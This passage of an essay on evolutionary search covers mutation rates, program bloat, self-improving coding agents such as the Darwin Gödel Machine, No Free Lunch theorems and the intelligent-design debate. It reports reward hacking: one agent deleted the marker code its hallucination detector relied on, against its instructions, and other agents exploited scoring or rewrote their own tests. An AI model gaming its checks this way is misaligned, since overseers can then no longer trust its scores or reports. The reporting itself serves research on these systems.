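| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

Clune and colleagues showed why by putting organisms with the best mutation rate in competition with otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The ones that never mutated won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. At 4.6 mutations per genome, only about 1% of offspring are exact copies. Many of the others are damaged, which harms the lineage in every generation, while a useful mutation may come much later or not at all.

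How close evolved mutation rates come to the best rate depends on the fitness landscape. When Clune and colleagues used a simple landscape with no valley between the peaks, or only a narrow one, the evolved rates were close to the best. As they widened the valley, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. A lower rate lengthens the wait for a useful mutation, which gives lineages with still lower rates more time to take over.

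### Why programs fill up with useless code

Bloat, the tendency of program trees to grow during a run without working any better, has a similar cause. The program x·x + 3 has five nodes. A longer program, x·x + 3 + 0·T, where T is any tree of 92 nodes, gives the same output and so gets the same score. Crossover in genetic programming usually replaces one branch per child, however large the program is. That branch always affects the output of the short program, but in the long one it lies inside T about 92% of the time, and the child then works exactly as well as its parent. The long program therefore leaves more undamaged descendants.

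The extra code protects a program only if the number of changes per child stays the same. If every node had a fixed chance of changing, the extra code would give no protection. Programs probably also grow for a second reason. Far more long programs than short ones produce any given output, so changes that don't affect the score tend to make programs longer.

The useless code protects a program from damage, but it also hinders improvement and slows each evaluation. The usual remedies are a limit on tree depth and a penalty for size, and a person has to set both. If the penalty is too strong, the population ends up as tiny programs that do very little.

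Low mutation rates and padded programs spread because they protect what a lineage already has. Selection rewards present fitness, and it favours *evolvability*, the capacity to yield useful variants, only indirectly, when those variants appear soon enough to help the lineage. A constantly changing environment may bring that benefit sooner. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation of proteins by Earl and Deem, in which faster or larger changes in the environment led to larger mutations. But when Clune and colleagues tried changing environments in Avida, the mutation rates still fell too low.

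### An agent that rewrites its own code

If the task is programming, current fitness and evolvability might rise together, because a better programmer should also be better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this assumption. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

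The system evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with the code that controls its tools and the way it works. The model itself never changes. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. The odds rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, and every agent keeps some chance.
2. Have a language model study the logs of the parent's test results and propose one new feature.
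3. Let the parent add the feature to its own code. The result is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real faults and requests from Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The system found ways to edit parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the method removed.

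| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. One ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than its parent, much as some steps in Avida's successful lineages were harmful. A search that kept only the best agent would have discarded that ancestor.

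In the fourth version, the agent that writes the changes never gets better, so comparing it with the full system shows how much self-improvement adds. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement came from ordinary search with a fixed improver. The remaining gain is some evidence that the improver got better. So is the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed improver. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the reduced versions.

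The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point with either of two Claude models.

In a separate experiment, the system gamed the measure used to score it. The model sometimes made up tool calls and results instead of using its tools, and Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. Their detector looked for special markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67 out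 of 2. The cheating happened even though the detection code was hidden from the agents, and it was more common when they could see the code.

### Successors that change more of the loop

The main successors change how the system picks parents, what evidence it uses to propose changes, or which parts of itself it can edit. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. This rewards evolvability directly, but the system has to wait for the descendants' results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier systems base each change on one agent's attempt at one task. Its own system compares evidence from several tasks and lineages.

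The original system could not edit the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the evolving program. This matters most outside programming, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its code. On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one. On predicting which research papers a conference would accept, it scored 71%, compared with 59% for the older system after people had adapted it to the task by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the correct format.

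Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and measured how much improvement each could produce in 50 attempts. The starting agent produced almost none, while the transferred agents produced a substantial improvement. This suggests that the transferred agents had learned something general about improving programs. However, the researchers write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

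In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility more directly. Their system, AIDE², evolves an agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The improved agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, it exploited the scoring in 32% of cases, down from 55% for the starting agent, although the search had not selected for this reduction.

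However, the engineers' agent wrote all 99 rewrites. To test whether an evolved agent would make better improvements, Srikanth and colleagues ran the search three times with an evolved agent and three times with the engineers' agent, always continuing from the same point. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

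AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the Gemini models that write its edits. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. The operation became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is valuable at Google's scale, but it would shorten a 100-day training run by only one day, and ten successive savings of that size would shorten it by less than 10%. Faster training makes the next model cheaper to produce, but it makes the model better at proposing edits only if Google uses the time saved for more training. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of feedback takes months.

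### Whether the gains compound

A fixed improver can produce a long series of gains, so a rising score does not show that the improver itself is getting better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a better test, which compares the systems that an earlier and a later improver produce from the same starting system and budget. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat this test and find that the advantage of later improvers keeps growing.

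Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared the improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the results were mixed in the other. In one of the four, an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, while the original added 4.9 to the same system. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole self-improvement loop at least twice and tested the results independently.

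Most of the direct evidence so far suggests that gains level off. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models 24 hours to improve a small model and the code around it. The best, GPT-6 Astra, closed more than four-fifths of the gap to a reference system. But the first version a model submitted for evaluation typically brought about three-quarters of its total gain, and was the largest improvement in 25 of 28 successful runs. The leading models did not change during the experiment, so it shows how hard it is to keep improving a system but not what happens when the improver also improves.

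*RSI-Env* (2026) describes an agent that revised its own code and raised its score on a set of factual questions from 82% to 85%. The revised agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88%. Two equal steps are too few to establish a trend, and gains on the chosen test sometimes came with losses on others.

Some of the gains may also come from simply making more attempts. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that evolving the code around a model does not consistently beat using the same budget for more attempts at each task. It also reports that STOP, an early program that rewrote its own improvement procedure, got better over successive rounds with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. Self-improvement may therefore require a model that can already recognize and make useful changes.

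*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a general reason why improvement levels off. If quality has an upper limit, returns must eventually diminish unless the set of changes an agent can reach keeps growing. Changing the code around a model may enlarge that set for a while, since a new tool makes other changes possible, but the paper argues that unlimited improvement would also require changing the model and the tests.

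### Worlds that run out of novelty

Digital worlds without a target might seem to avoid this limit, since no one has decided what the best design is. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. He had not planned any of the programs that evolved from it. Parasites soon appeared, with about 45 instructions and no copying code of their own, so they ran their neighbours' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and other programs evolved that took over the parasites' processor time.

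In Tierra, the early burst of new ways of life did not continue. Later changes were mostly shorter or faster ways of copying, and variations on relationships that had already appeared. Selection in Tierra favours fast copying, and a shorter program takes less time to copy, so complexity is often a disadvantage. Avida counters this by rewarding nine logic functions, but an organism that performs all nine can gain only by working or copying faster.

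Researchers disagree about how to measure the decline. Counting new genotypes is useless, because mutation keeps producing them even when nothing of interest happens. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed measuring how long new components persist against a "shadow" run in which survival is random. A component that lasts much longer than it would in the shadow run is probably useful. By this measure, adaptive novelty kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds they tested.

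In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a digital world he had built, passed the test. People who accept the test can count Geb as open-ended, but others object that lasting components need not be complex or interesting. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues cite a more recent definition, under which an open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. This definition excludes random noise, but it makes whether a system counts as open-ended depend on who is observing. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly about which kind of novelty they want.

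### No free lunch

The limits of these systems raise an older question, whether a search can ever find more than people put into it. Discussions of this question usually start with the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the main result is that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible fitness functions.

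More exactly, take a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores, and let a and b be any two algorithms that never score the same design twice. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where d is any sequence of m scores, P is the probability that the algorithm obtains that sequence on the fitness function f, and both sums run over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

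Averaged over all possible fitness functions, an algorithm that climbs towards higher scores does no better than one that climbs down. Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each can score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible fitness functions. If A scores 0, four functions remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and C scores 1 in two of them, so A's score gives no reason to try B before C. The same holds for any number of designs.

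The no-free-lunch theorem depends on averaging over every function, most of which have no pattern. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that for a smaller set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores among the designs always gives another function in the set.

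Needle meets this condition if its target is equally likely to be any string, since moving the single 1 to another string gives another Needle. OneMax with a hidden target does not meet it, as the two-bit case shows. The target scores 2, the opposite string scores 0 and the other two score 1. Those scores can be distributed among the four strings in 12 ways, but OneMax allows only the four that put the 2 and the 0 on opposite strings. A search that finds a 0 at 00 can therefore go straight to 11. If all 12 arrangements were equally likely, finding the 0 would not help locate the 2.

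Igel and Toussaint add that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that practical problems are unlikely to form one. The 2014 paper reaches a similar conclusion for functions of real numbers, where the theorem holds only in a few extreme cases. So the theorems rule out a search method that is best for every problem, but they still allow one that works well on most problems people care about.

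### The argument that the designer smuggles in the answer

William Dembski, a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, and the engineer Robert Marks drew a stronger conclusion. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, argue that when an evolutionary algorithm succeeds, the information that made this possible came from its programmer. They measure this contribution as *active information*,

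I₊ = log₂(q/p),

where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the actual search does.

Their example is a lock with five wheels numbered 0 to 9. With eight different guesses, the chance of opening it is 8 in 100,000. Someone who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, so the chance is 8 in 3,125, or 32 times higher. The active information is log₂ 32, or 5 bits.

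Dembski and Marks apply the same measure to evolutionary searches. Finding a hidden 100-bit string by blind search is a 100-bit problem. A climber that starts with every bit wrong, flips one bit at a time and keeps improvements needs about 519 evaluations, so it gains about 0.19 bits from each. They trace this information to the score, which shows whether the search is getting closer to the target. They conclude that it is wrong to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information. In *The Search for a Search*, they then ask where a successful search gets the help it needs.

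They are right that the score has to contain useful information, as the difference between OneMax and Needle shows. The dispute is about whether that information has to come from someone who knows the answer.

Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, reply to a later version of the argument, which compares a search with the average of all possible searches. They note that this average includes searches that ignore fitness and searches that seek out the worst designs. Their counterexample is a simple climber on DNA sequences of 1,000 bases. Each sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ by one base, and the climber moves to the fittest neighbour if it is fitter than the current sequence. After one move from a random start, the climber is about 3,001 times as likely as a blind guess to be at the best sequence. By the formula above, this is about 11.6 bits of active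 information, yet nobody needed to know the best sequence, because the climber needs only differences in fitness.

This advantage exists even if the fitnesses are completely random. In English's simulations on such landscapes, climbers typically stopped at peaks higher than 99.98% of all sequences. Real landscapes are smoother, and Felsenstein and English attribute this to physics. Distant parts of a system usually interact weakly, so one small change rarely alters everything. They leave the question of whether someone chose the laws of physics to cosmologists. They also object to treating evolution as a search for a fixed target, since a species can flourish without reaching the fittest possible genotype.

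The objection has more force in engineering, where someone does write the score, but a person can write a score without knowing the solution. For example, anyone can write a test for whether two numbers multiply to 8,633 without knowing that its prime factors are 89 and 97, even though the test completely determines them. The weasel program's score contained the target phrase. The antenna's score, however, contained a list of angles and the signal strength wanted at each, and nobody at NASA knew that a bent wire would provide it. The engineers supplied these requirements, a simulator to check designs, and a range of shapes to try, and the search found a shape that worked.

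Active information can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much better a search does than chance, not what its author knew. It is also hard to calculate for practical problems. To find p for the antenna, someone would have to know what fraction of all possible bent wires meet the specification.

### What people chose in three searches

The searches that produced the antenna, the tone discriminator and AlphaEvolve's programs all depended on human decisions. The table describes the version of the antenna search that used real numbers.

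| | NASA antenna | Tone discriminator | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | Coordinates of the bends in one arm, copied four times | 1,800 bits that set a 10 by 10 corner of a chip | Program text, in the parts that the user marks |
| Variation | Small random changes at a set rate | Crossover of 70% of pairs, and 2.7 bit flips per child | Edits by a language model that has read earlier programs and the user's advice |
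| Score | Shortfall in gain, summed over angles and frequencies | Difference between the average outputs for two tones | A program written by the user |
| Budget | 50 designs per generation | 50 circuits per generation, five seconds each | Limits on computing time set by the user |
| Stopping | After 100 generations, or earlier if scores stopped improving | Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000 | The user decides |

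Variation is the part of the search that has changed the most. NASA's group and Thompson both specified random changes and their rates, while AlphaEvolve's user leaves the edits to a language model and can let the instructions in its prompts evolve too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that makes the edits is also the one that evolves. Scoring has changed the least, and a person decided what counted as better in each of these searches.

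The table leaves out repairs such as Thompson's adjusted constants, the NASA group's switch to a single arm, and the better score that Georgiev and colleagues used for touching cylinders. In each case, a person saw what was limiting the search and changed it.

Some newer systems have also begun to change how their designs are scored. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the system changed its own evaluator, grading rules or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard for the changes. Without one, a rising score may mean better designs or easier tests, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.
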